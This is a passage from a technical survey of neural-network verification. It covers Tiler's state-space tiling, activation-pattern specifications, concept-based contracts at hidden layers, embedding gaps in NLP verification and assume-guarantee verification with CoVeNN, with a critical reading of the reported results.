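where A and b define the linear formula and u_low and u_high are the permitted deviations. The tools found a violation in only one of the 60 queries. These proofs let engineers analyse the simple formulas in place of the network. They don't show that the network steers well, because the formulas describe what it does and nobody chose them as what it should do.

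### Specifying the world behind the image

All of these cases start with a reference procedure or equations that apply directly to the network's inputs. Camera images usually have neither. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) instead specify the situation that produced the image. It is easy to calculate what a camera sees from a known position, even if it is hard to work out the position from the image.

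Their specification has three parts. The state space S contains every relevant state of the world. The observation process g gives the set of inputs that each state s can produce. The function λ gives the correct answer for each state. Together they determine the acceptable answers for an input x:

f̂(x) = all values λ(s) for states s in S that can produce x.

Several states may produce the same picture, so f̂(x) can contain several values. The network's error at x is the distance between its output and the furthest of these values. If two states 10 centimetres apart look identical, every network is wrong by at least 5 centimetres for one of them.

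Yang and Rinard applied this to an idealised straight road with a centre line and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height can move sideways by up to 40 units from the centre line, where one unit is about 5 centimetres, and can turn by up to 60 degrees in either direction. It produces grey images of 32 × 32 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network on 130,000 of these images to estimate the camera's sideways offset δ and angle θ. A state is the pair (δ, θ), which is also the correct answer.

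The algorithm, Tiler, divides the state space into small rectangles and handles each in the same way:

1. It reads off the range of correct answers, from l to u, from the sides of the rectangle.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have for any camera position in the rectangle. These limits form a box that contains all the possible images.
3. It finds the lowest and highest outputs of the network on this box, l′ and u′, by mixed-integer programming.
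4. It calculates the largest possible error, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For example, if the true offset is between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output is between 9.7 and 10.6, the error can't exceed 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6. The largest such bound over all rectangles limits the error for every image the modelled camera can take.

Rectangles with sides of 0.1 divide the state space into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. Each tile required four optimisation problems, one for the lower and one for the upper limit of each output. The whole calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The following table compares the proved bounds with the largest errors that the team found by sampling:

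| Estimate | Proved limit on the error | Largest error found | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 80 units (4 m) |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° | 120° |

An error of up to 63 centimetres is large for a vehicle on a road, but this limit applies to only a small part of the state space. For 99% of the camera positions, the proved limit on the offset error is 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. In most of the tiles with high limits, the network actually makes large errors, so better training would help there more than better verification.

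Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. The box lets every pixel vary independently, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, so it includes images that the camera could never take. Each tile also covers a range of correct answers, so even a perfect network would get an error limit equal to the width of the tile. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but increase the number of problems to solve. However, the total time rose again once the sides exceeded 0.2, because many more ReLUs were undecided in each tile.

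Tiler also works for classifiers, with a stricter condition. A tile passes only if all its states have the same correct label and the network gives that label throughout the box. A tile that crosses the border between two classes can never pass, however good the network is.

### How the number of tiles grows

The number of pixels hardly affects the number of tiles, because Tiler divides the ranges of the two state variables, not those of the 1,024 pixels. But k state variables with m steps each require m^k tiles. If the camera's height also varied and required 1,000 steps, there would be 960 million tiles, and the same processors would take about 20 months. With a fourth variable of as many steps, they would take 1,700 years.

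A real road scene has far more than four variables, because the weather, the position of the sun, the wear on the paint and every other vehicle all affect the image. Yang and Rinard expect their approach to suit problems with few state variables and an observation process that engineers can model precisely. The argument against complete specifications still holds for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, which meet neither condition. The state would have to include which digit the writer meant, and a model of the observation process would have to cover every way people write a 7.

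### When the observation model is wrong

The proof covers the images that g can produce. A real camera adds noise, and a shadow or a parked car changes many pixels at once. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their modelled camera could take a given image. But it is easy to check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. If it doesn't, the system can treat the network's answer as unverified.

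If the image lies in a box, the network's output is close to its output for some image that the model allows. The output can still be wrong, because the real scene may differ from the model in a way that can't be detected from the image. Suppose the road, its markings and the camera's height are all 10% smaller than in the model. A camera 36 units from the centre line then takes exactly the image that the model gives for an offset of 40. This image lies in a box and the proof applies, but a network that is perfect according to the model outputs 40, which is wrong by 4 units.

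Since g gives a set of images for each state, engineers can make the model more conservative by including every image within a certain amount of noise. This widens the boxes, leaves more neurons undecided and loosens the error limits. They can also turn a doubtful assumption into a state variable, though this requires many more tiles. If the scene's scale may be 90% to 100% of the assumed scale, the picture in the example is consistent with every offset from 36 to 40. The best possible answer is then 38, which may be wrong by up to 2 units, and training and verification cannot reduce that error without information from outside the image.

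## Activation patterns as specifications

A complete specification for handwritten digits would need a model of every way people write them, which nobody has. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) instead base a specification on the trained network's own activations. They record which hidden neurons are usually active for each digit, then use a verifier to prove that every image producing the same pattern gets that digit's label.

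### The case against local neighbourhoods

Geng and colleagues call local robustness "data as specification", since it defines correct behaviour only by reference examples. They consider it overfitted because it certifies small regions around known pictures and may not extend to new pictures.

For example, one MNIST test image of a 1 is at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294 from the closest training image. But the network labels an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away, as an 8. Any region that a verifier can prove around the training image therefore has a radius below 0.2, far too small to reach the test image.

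A more robust network wouldn't solve the problem, because regions with a radius of 0.5294 around different digits overlap.

Geng and colleagues also measured the L-infinity distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. For each digit, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 VNN-COMP queries. Such gaps are almost unavoidable with this metric, because a single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other puts the two images at the maximum distance of 1. They conclude that proofs around training images cover 0% of the test images.

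### Patterns of active and inactive neurons

A neural activation pattern (NAP) is a pair P = (A, D), where A is a set of neurons required to be active and D is a set required to be inactive. An input follows the pattern if it puts all these neurons in the required states. Neurons outside both sets may be in either state. Every input follows the empty pattern, and adding a neuron to A or D can only shrink the set of inputs that follow the pattern.

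For the small network, take the pattern that requires both hidden neurons to be active. The output is then

y = 2x1 ≤ 2.

This one linear calculation proves y ≤ 2.5 for every input that follows the pattern. These inputs form the right-hand triangle of the square, where x1 is greater than both x2 and −x2. The pattern gives no guarantee for the other three quarters of the square. A verifier that splits on neurons handles the same case but must also prove the remaining cases.

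Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou. For a neuron that the pattern requires to be active, they replaced h = max(z, 0) with the linear constraints h = z and z ≥ 0. Marabou then no longer has to split any neuron in the pattern.

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, as Roy and colleagues describe, the keyword declare-hidden lets a query state such a condition. For the pattern above, the query is as follows (four more assertions, omitted here, keep X inside the square):

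```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden Z real [2] "pre_relu")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (> Z[0] 0.0))
(assert (> Z[1] 0.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The text in quotation marks is the model file's name for the pair z1 and z2. The answer is "unsat", which proves the property. The standard lets developers declare that their tools do not support hidden values.

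### Decision patterns before 2023

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues had already used such patterns as preconditions. They compare a pattern to a path through an ordinary program, because the states of the neurons determine which linear function the network computes, just as the branches taken determine what a program computes. Networks learn from examples and usually come without written requirements, so the team wanted to infer specifications automatically.

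Their running example has two inputs, two hidden layers and two classes:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

score of class 1 = c − d, score of class 2 = d − c

If a is active and b is inactive, then c is positive and d is zero, so the network always predicts class 1. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern minimal if dropping any neuron from it breaks the guarantee, and this pattern is minimal. Without the condition on b, the pattern would include the input (1, 0.9), which the network assigns to class 2. Without the condition on a, it would include the input (−1, 0), which produces a tie.

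The inputs that follow this pattern satisfy x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Gopinath and colleagues prove that if a pattern includes every neuron that feeds into the ones it constrains, the inputs that follow it form a convex region described by linear inequalities. Recording the state of every neuron for any single input gives such a pattern, but it may fit hardly any other inputs.

For this reason they also study patterns that constrain only one later layer. Requiring c to be active and d to be inactive also guarantees class 1, and this pattern covers inputs such as (1, 0), which the first pattern excludes because b is active there. A pattern on a later layer generally covers several convex regions. But if the layer is too close to the output, the pattern may do little more than restate the prediction.

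The team found patterns either by refining them step by step and checking the results with *Reluplex*, or by training a decision tree on recorded neuron states. If a proof would take too long, they suggest using separate data to estimate how often inputs that follow the pattern produce the desired output.

### Mining a pattern from training images

Geng and colleagues look for one dominant pattern per label, with neurons from all hidden layers. They run the network on every training image with that label and count how often each neuron is active. A relaxation factor δ, which must be above 0.5, then sorts the neurons:

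- A neuron joins A if it is active for at least a share δ of the images.
- It joins D if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ.
- Otherwise the pattern leaves it out.

They demonstrate this on a network with six hidden neurons that separates 20 points in the plane into two classes. In the table, + means active and − means inactive.

| Label | States of neurons 1 to 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + − − + − + | 8 |
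| 0 | + + − + − + | 2 |
| 1 | + + − − + − | 7 |
| 1 | − + − − + − | 2 |
| 1 | + + − − + + | 1 |

At δ = 1, the pattern for label 0 requires neurons 1, 4 and 6 to be active and neurons 3 and 5 to be inactive. The pattern for label 1 requires neurons 2 and 5 to be active and neurons 3 and 4 to be inactive.

At δ = 0.8, the pattern for label 1 also includes neuron 1, which is active for eight of the ten points, and neuron 6, which is inactive for nine. Only seven of the ten points meet all six conditions. The algorithm applies δ to each neuron separately, so the share of images that follow the whole pattern can be lower than δ. The formal definition of a δ-relaxed pattern requires a share δ of the images to follow the whole pattern, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm only approximates this.

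With hundreds of neurons in each pattern, the difference is much larger. The following counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images come from their results, with the totals added up over the ten digits:

| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 | Other digits that follow it | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
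| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which excludes other digits but also most of the right ones. Some of the 208 cases at δ = 1 are badly written digits, and Geng and colleagues argue that people would agree with the network's classification rather than the official label.

### Three properties to verify

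Geng and colleagues propose three properties. Let P_i be the pattern for label i and f_i(x) the network's score for that label.

Non-ambiguity requires that no input follow the patterns of two different labels:

for every x and all labels i ≠ j: x does not follow both P_i and P_j.

Pattern robustness requires the pattern to guarantee the label:

for every x that follows P_i: f_i(x) > f_j(x) for every label j ≠ i.

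The last property, which they call NAP-augmented robustness, adds a distance limit around a reference input x0 with label i:

for every x that follows P_i with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε: f_i(x) > f_j(x) for every label j ≠ i.

We can sometimes establish non-ambiguity without a verifier. In the 20-point example, one pattern requires neuron 4 to be active and the other requires it to be inactive, so no input can follow both. (The paper mistakenly states that non-ambiguity fails in such a case.) Non-ambiguity also follows if two patterns are robust, since an input can't have two different highest scores.

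NAP-augmented robustness is the weakest requirement. Pattern robustness implies it for any ε, and ordinary local robustness implies it at the same ε. Its definition doesn't require x0 itself to follow the pattern, so the property holds vacuously if no input within the distance limit follows it.

### Results on MNIST

The experiments used MNIST networks from VNN-COMP 2021 with four or six layers of 256 neurons. Each Marabou query had a ten-minute time limit. For any two digits, the team could construct an input that followed both patterns at δ = 1, but they proved non-ambiguity for every pair at δ = 0.99.

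They then returned to the 1 with an adversarial example at distance 0.2, and checked each of the nine wrong labels separately:

| Pictures covered | Labels ruled out | Labels with a counterexample | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2, no pattern | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within 0.2, pattern for 1 at δ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Within 0.2, pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any distance, pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

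The δ = 1 pattern resolved three of the six queries that had timed out, giving two proofs and a counterexample, so fixing neuron states made the queries easier even where the property was still false. The last row shows the main result, that every possible image following the δ = 0.99 pattern gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow this pattern. Geng and colleagues believe that no earlier specification for MNIST had covered a substantial share of unseen images.

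The 84% that the abstract gives as the coverage of MNIST is for this digit only. For each of the other digits, 71% to 82% of the test images follow the digit's pattern at the same δ, and the paper contains no proofs over the whole input space for those patterns.

In another of its experiments, the team took seven MNIST queries with known counterexamples and added the pattern as a condition. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. For the seventh, it found a picture that follows the pattern for 9 but gets the label 4, so that pattern doesn't guarantee the label in this four-layer network.

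The work first appeared as a preprint, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), with the same results. The last row of the table above has no ε in the preprint and ε = 1 in the conference version, which are equivalent because pixel values run from 0 to 1. The preprint describes the pattern for 1 as a "candidate" machine-checkable definition of the digit, and the conference version describes it as a "reasonable" one.

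"Candidate" fits the evidence better because the pattern excludes 176 of the test images of a 1, and the proof establishes only how the network labels images that follow the pattern. Many of those images may not look like any digit. The conference version mentions "garbage" images in its discussion of CIFAR-10.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 the team used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and seven images with known counterexamples. No pattern existed at δ = 1, so they used lower values. The table shows how many of the seven NAP-augmented properties Marabou proved within 30 minutes each:

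| δ | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Geng and colleagues emphasise the last figure, 3 of 7 at ten times the usual radius. They calculate that this region is 10^3072 times as large as the usual one, but the activation pattern excludes an unknown part of it.

The figure is weak evidence that the method works on harder images. Each query ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels, the one that comes next in the dataset's list. On MNIST, only 8% of the test images follow their digit's pattern at δ = 0.90, and the paper doesn't give the percentage for CIFAR-10. It also doesn't report whether the seven reference images follow the patterns, so some of the proofs may cover few real photographs or none.

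### The coarsest pattern that suffices

A mined pattern contains every neuron that behaves consistently, even if it isn't necessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a pattern that still guarantees the label with as few conditions as possible. Removing a condition can only add inputs to the region, so the proof covers more unseen pictures. The remaining neurons also suggest which parts of the network its robustness depends on.

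A revised version, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the gain with an ACAS Xu network. The team mapped a head-on encounter in two dimensions and marked the area where the network advises a weak left turn. The first pattern covered 21% of this area, and dropping a few neurons from the pattern raised the share to 54%.

The simplest search, called Coarsen, drops one neuron at a time from the pattern and runs the verifier again. If the proof fails, Coarsen puts the neuron back. One pass is enough, because a necessary neuron stays necessary when others are dropped. The larger region still contains the counterexample.

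Suppose the small network must satisfy y ≤ 1.5, and the search starts by requiring both hidden neurons to be inactive, which gives y = 0. If the search drops the condition on h1, the input (1, 1) still meets the condition on h2 but gives y = 2, which violates the property. If it drops only the condition on h2, the input (1, −1) meets the condition on h1 and also gives y = 2. The search therefore keeps both conditions. For y ≤ 2.5 it would drop both, because the property holds on the whole square.

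The result may depend on the order in which the search drops neurons. If one neuron is sufficient alone and two others are sufficient together, a search that drops the single neuron first ends with the pair. The 2024 version defines a minimal pattern as one with the fewest neurons, and includes an exhaustive search that may need up to 2^n verifier calls for n neurons. The 2025 version requires only that no neuron can be dropped from the pattern, a condition that Coarsen's result meets.

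Two other methods use fewer calls. StochCoarsen drops random groups of neurons and keeps the smaller pattern whenever the proof still succeeds. If s neurons are necessary, it keeps each neuron with probability e^(−1/s), so all s survive a round with probability 1/e, about 37%. The expected number of calls grows in proportion to s log n. OptAdvPrune starts with adversarial examples. Because the network mislabels each of these inputs, at least one neuron in any sufficient pattern must be in a different state from the one the pattern requires. The method collects all the neurons that differ and checks whether they form a sufficient pattern.

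For the digit 0 and the MNIST network with four layers, Geng and colleagues report these results in the 2025 version:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

With a limit of five minutes per call, Coarsen could take up to 63 hours for one digit. If a call times out, the neuron stays in the pattern, so the result may still contain neurons that the proof doesn't need.

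Coarsen probably improves coverage by less than the 27 percentage points the table suggests. The 2024 version gives 80.5% for a mined pattern of the same size, and the counts from 2023 give 79%, which would make the improvement 18 to 20 points.

The team also estimates that the region for the digit 0 grew by a factor of about 10^8, based on comparing boxes fitted inside the two regions. A 784-dimensional box grows by that factor if each side becomes only 2.4% longer.

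It is unclear for how many digits the method works. In the 2024 version, the team reports MNIST results only for 0, 1 and 4, because the other digits timed out or failed verification. The 2025 version has an appendix with results for the other seven. For six of them, including 9, the pattern sizes are identical to those of 0, 1 or 4, which suggests a copying error. The result for 9 also conflicts with the counterexample from 2023.

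### When the network supplies the specification

The pattern is taken from the network being verified. If the network processes some 7s exactly as it processes 1s, those 7s follow the pattern for 1, and the proof guarantees that the network mislabels all of them as 1. Pattern robustness therefore shows that the network gives the same label to every input that follows the pattern, but checking whether that label is correct requires labels from people.

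The test images provide some of this evidence. None of the 8,865 images of other digits followed the verified pattern for 1. By the formula for rare failures, fewer than 8 in 10,000 such images should follow it, with 99.9% confidence. This evidence is statistical and would be just as strong without the proof, but it assumes that the test images are an independent sample and that nobody used them to choose δ.

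Another objection is that the proofs don't cover inputs outside the pattern. The seven MNIST queries had counterexamples before Geng and colleagues added the pattern as a condition. The new properties hold because they exclude those counterexamples, which the network still mislabels. An attacker has no reason to stay inside the pattern, so a proof about the pattern alone doesn't make a deployed classifier safer.

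One reply is to check the pattern while the system runs. The network calculates the neuron states anyway, so comparing them with a stored pattern takes little time. If the states match the pattern for the predicted label, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it abstains and passes the input to a person or a slower method. According to Geng and colleagues, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger showed in 2021 that checking activation patterns this way can reveal inputs from unfamiliar classes.

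Geng and colleagues tested this defence on VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they examined. This network is too large for their verifier, so the patterns were unproved estimates. They chose images that the network labelled correctly and that followed the pattern for their class, then used two standard attacks to produce 100 adversarial versions of each image. None of the adversarial versions followed that pattern. However, the team describes no attack designed to keep following the pattern, and an attacker who knew about the check would try one.

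During the run-time check, the proof only confirms a label the system already knows, because the system has to run the network before it can compare the states. The proof is more useful for inputs that the system hasn't run. If bound propagation shows that every neuron in a verified pattern keeps its required state within ε of a new picture, the label is guaranteed throughout that region without any splitting. A coarser pattern makes this easier to show because fewer neurons have to keep their states.

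Abstention also leaves many inputs unanswered. A system that relied only on the coarsest patterns for 0, 1 and 4 would answer for about 3,040 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, not counting any other digits that happened to follow those patterns. An attacker could also make it abstain more often by altering images so that they fall just outside the patterns.

Engineers also have to mine the pattern and prove it again after retraining, because the states of individual neurons may no longer mean what they did. Mining takes one run per training image, but the proof takes at least one verifier call per digit, and coarsening takes dozens or hundreds more. Some weight changes leave every activation pattern intact. For example, doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it breaks the specification "h1 is at most 2", but it doesn't affect the patterns because z1 keeps its sign.

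When the network changes, a local robustness query can stay the same, but its proof must be redone. A query with a hidden value may need editing even if only the model file changes, because `declare-hidden` refers to a name in that file, and re-exporting the model can change the name. In the new network, engineers can at least look for features that people have named, but a list of neuron numbers gives them nothing to look for.

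## Learned concepts and contracts at hidden layers

An engineer may want to require that a driving network never steer sharply left when the road bends sharply right. The postcondition is easy to write because it limits one output, but the precondition is harder because nobody can list the pixel values that make up a picture of a sharp right bend. An activation pattern doesn't help unless somebody knows what its neurons represent. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) train a small classifier to recognise the bend from the network's hidden values and use the classifier's output as the precondition.

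### From a labelled concept to a query

The team studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and returns the next point and direction for a car to follow. Suppose we cut such a network at a hidden layer near the output and write it as f(x) = g(e(x)). The first part, e, turns the image x into a list of hidden values n, and the second part, g, turns n into a steering output. The method then has five steps:

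1. People label training images according to whether the road bends sharply right.
2. Engineers train a classifier c on the hidden values of these images, so that c(n) = 1 means "sharp right bend". It should get every training image right.
3. They record the lowest and highest value that each neuron at the cut takes on the training images. These limits define a region S.
4. A verifier checks whether any n in S gives both c(n) = 1 and an output g(n) that steers sharply left. If there is none, the property holds throughout S.
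5. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the hidden values for each new image lie in S and raises a warning if they don't.

The query in step 4 includes neither the pixels nor the layers in e. In the paper's illustration, the network is cut at a layer with five neurons, so the effective input dimension is five even if the camera has millions of pixels.

Verification would also be sound without S. Every image produces some n, so if no list of numbers met both conditions in step 4, no image could violate the property. But the proof usually fails on hidden values that no real image produces. Bound propagation from the pixels gives sound limits on n, but these limits are often too loose. They also cover images of pure noise, and Cheng and colleagues report that verification over all possible pixel values always found counterexamples that experts rejected as unlike anything a camera would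 see. A region taken from data avoids most of these counterexamples, but the proof then needs the monitor.

Even this region was often too large, so the team sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose neurons n1 and n2 each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, and the steering output is n1 − n2. The separate ranges allow any output from −1 to 1, but the recorded difference limits it to between −0.1 and 0.1.

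The training images were taken on a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes. The team used mixed-integer programming to prove that the network can't suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right, as long as the hidden values stay in the region and the classifier recognises the bend. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself has a weakness.

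The classifier did little better than chance on another concept, whether there is traffic in the adjacent lanes. Layers near the output tend to discard information that the output doesn't need. An earlier layer might still contain it, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse and probably more neurons.

### How the classifier's errors weaken the claim

The proof covers every n in S with c(n) = 1. To apply it to roads, engineers also need c to recognise every sharp right bend, and only labelled images can provide evidence of that.

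Suppose people label 100,000 new images, with these results:

| | Sharp right bend | No sharp right bend |
|---|---|---|
| c(n) = 1 | 4,900 | 1,000 |
| c(n) = 0 | 100 | 94,000 |

The 100 missed bends weaken the claim because the proof doesn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues call the probability that an image is a missed bend γ, here 100/100,000 = 0.1%, and conclude that the property holds with probability 1 − γ = 99.9%. They also require the network to steer safely on every bend in the training data that the classifier misses. The proof does cover the 1,000 false alarms, which may make the proof harder but don't weaken the claim.

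This figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because most images don't show a sharp right bend. A useless classifier that always output "no bend" would have γ = 5%. The verifier would succeed immediately, because no n meets the precondition, and the guarantee would still be 95%. A better measure is the share of real bends that the classifier recognises, which is 98% in the example and 0% for the useless classifier. If the monitor also raised a warning on 50 of the 4,900 recognised bends, the proof would cover 4,850 of the 5,000 real bends, or 97%.

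These rates are also estimates. If a classifier recognised all of 3,000 new bends, and the images were an independent sample of the roads where the car will drive, the formula for rare failures would give an upper bound of 0.23% on its miss rate, with 99.9% confidence. Cheng and colleagues don't report γ for the Audi network.

The bends the classifier misses may also be the most dangerous. The classifier and the steering layers use the same hidden values, so if e maps an image of a right bend to hidden values typical of a left bend, the classifier misses the right bend and the car steers left. The monitor may not flag the error, since these values are normal for a left bend. An attacker could alter the image to cause this.

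### Concepts from vision-language models

Labelling images for every concept takes a lot of work. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors, which are lists of 512 numbers, and the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The paper represents the concept "metallic" as the average of CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

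They then fit a linear map that turns the hidden values w of an image classifier into an estimate of CLIP's list for the same image, z = Mw + d. This lets them write properties such as "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears". If a and b are the directions for wheels and ears, the conclusion is

cos(z, a) > cos(z, b), or equivalently z · (a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖) > 0.

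The length of z cancels, leaving a linear condition. The experiment's classifier, a ResNet18, computes its ten scores from the last 512 hidden values with a single linear layer. Each query is therefore a linear program, which took at most a few seconds to solve, and the verifier does not have to analyse the layers before the cut.

Mangal and colleagues tested only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images. They drew a box around the hidden values of all the images that the network classified as trucks, and the solver found violations inside it. Smaller boxes, based on the decision patterns of Gopinath and colleagues, had smaller violations. Two boxes for trucks and one for cars satisfied every property, but each contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as local robustness does.

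The map can also carry over the network's mistakes. The ResNet18 classified one picture of a plane as "ship". CLIP classified the picture correctly, but it classified the mapped hidden values as "ship". *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses the same kind of map to debug a vision model and analyse it while it runs.

### Regions that may contain no sentence

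Verification of text classifiers also usually starts at an internal representation. The safeNLP queries, for example, cover boxes of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that Sentence-BERT produces. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap and measure its effect in *NLP Verification*.

They used 3,400 questions about whether a chatbot is human and 989 medical queries. Around each sentence they drew either a cube of fixed size or, as in safeNLP, a box around several rewordings. They then generated 144,500 new versions of the chatbot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries, and counted how many fell inside any of the regions. The table gives results for an ordinarily trained classifier and the verifier ERAN:

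| Region around each sentence | Chatbot: regions proved | Chatbot: new versions inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: new versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are the easiest to verify, but the 989 medical cubes together contained only ten of the new versions. *ANTONIO* (2023), which introduced an earlier form of this method, argues that verifying such cubes gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy.

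For the chatbot questions, the boxes around rewordings had nearly the same average volume as the larger cubes but did better on both measures, so the shape of the region matters as well as its size. Training the classifier against the worst points in such boxes helped further. The verifier Marabou proved up to 45% of the boxes for the chatbot questions and 82% for the medical queries. α,β-CROWN proved 88% of the medical boxes.

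The figures for new versions inside the regions are probably too high a measure of what the proofs cover, because they count every region, including those the verifier couldn't prove. The new versions also come partly from the same kinds of rewording that produced the boxes, and real users may phrase things differently.

A region can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a verified region contains both sentences, the classifier is guaranteed to give the second the same label as the first, which is wrong.

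### Proving a contract for each part

In the methods above, the region at the hidden layer comes from data, so new inputs may fall outside it. Assume-guarantee verification instead proves that the hidden values stay in the region. It splits the network into a first part N1 and a second part N2 and looks for a condition I on the values between them such that

x ∈ X ⇒ N1(x) ∈ I, and

n ∈ I ⇒ N2(n) ∈ Y.

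Together, these prove that every x in X gives an output in Y. The condition I is a contract that N1 guarantees and N2 assumes. This is an ordinary proof of an input-output property, with no monitor or error rate.

The hard part is finding I. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, CoVeNN, that searches for I automatically. In the paper's example, x1 lies between −2 and 2, x2 lies between −1 and 1, and the property is y1 > y2. Two neurons, n1 and n2, connect the parts.

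Bound propagation through the first part gives −5 ≤ n1 ≤ 5 and −10 ≤ n2 ≤ 10. This contract is valid but too wide to prove the property of the second part. CoVeNN then runs the first part to search for extreme values, which gives ranges of −2 to 2 for n1 and −4 to 4 for n2. These ranges are probably too narrow, because a search can miss the true extremes. CoVeNN therefore tries intermediate ranges of −3 to 3 and −5 to 5.

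The verifier can't prove these limits either, but its failed attempt still gives a bound. For example, it may fail to prove that n1 + 3 ≥ 0 but prove that n1 + 3 ≥ −1, which means n1 ≥ −4. CoVeNN uses such bounds to widen the contract's ranges to [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. The first part now satisfies the contract, and the second part satisfies y1 > y2 whenever the contract holds.

The method is sound if the underlying verifier is, but it is incomplete. For the small network from the first section, even the tightest separate ranges for h1 and h2 prove only y ≤ 4, so no refinement can establish y ≤ 2.5. The contract h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5 would be enough, but CoVeNN's contracts bound each neuron separately.

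The main benefit is lower memory use, because the verifier handles one part at a time. Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on seven networks with 20 to 110 layers. Four were image classifiers, and three were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. Each query ran for up to an hour on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
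| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without refining contracts | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

CoVeNN split the largest classifier, which has about a million neurons, into three parts and proved 13 of 20 properties. No method found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, so those that no tool proved remain undecided.

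The nearly sevenfold gain over NeuralSAT partly reflects the choice of networks. The team deliberately looked for problems that existing tools could not solve, and on five of the seven networks neither verifier proved anything on its own. On the smallest classifier, where memory was sufficient, NeuralSAT proved 11 properties both with and without CoVeNN.

Contracts can also connect a network to the system around it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the camera and the perception network from the controller and the vehicle's motion, which established methods can analyse. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from a safety property of the whole system. A language called Vehicle translates this specification into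 queries for Marabou and code for a theorem prover, where engineers can prove the rest.

If such a contract contains a learned concept, the concept's error rate carries over to the claim about the system. With γ = 0.1%, a car that processes ten images a second would process an uncovered image every 100 seconds on average. Consecutive images are similar, so the classifier would probably miss the same bend several times in a row.

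## Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A contract at a hidden layer can make an input-output property easier to prove, even though the property isn't about that layer. An explanation of how the whole network works might help in the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by working out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a small transformer into proofs that take far less computation than running the network on every input.

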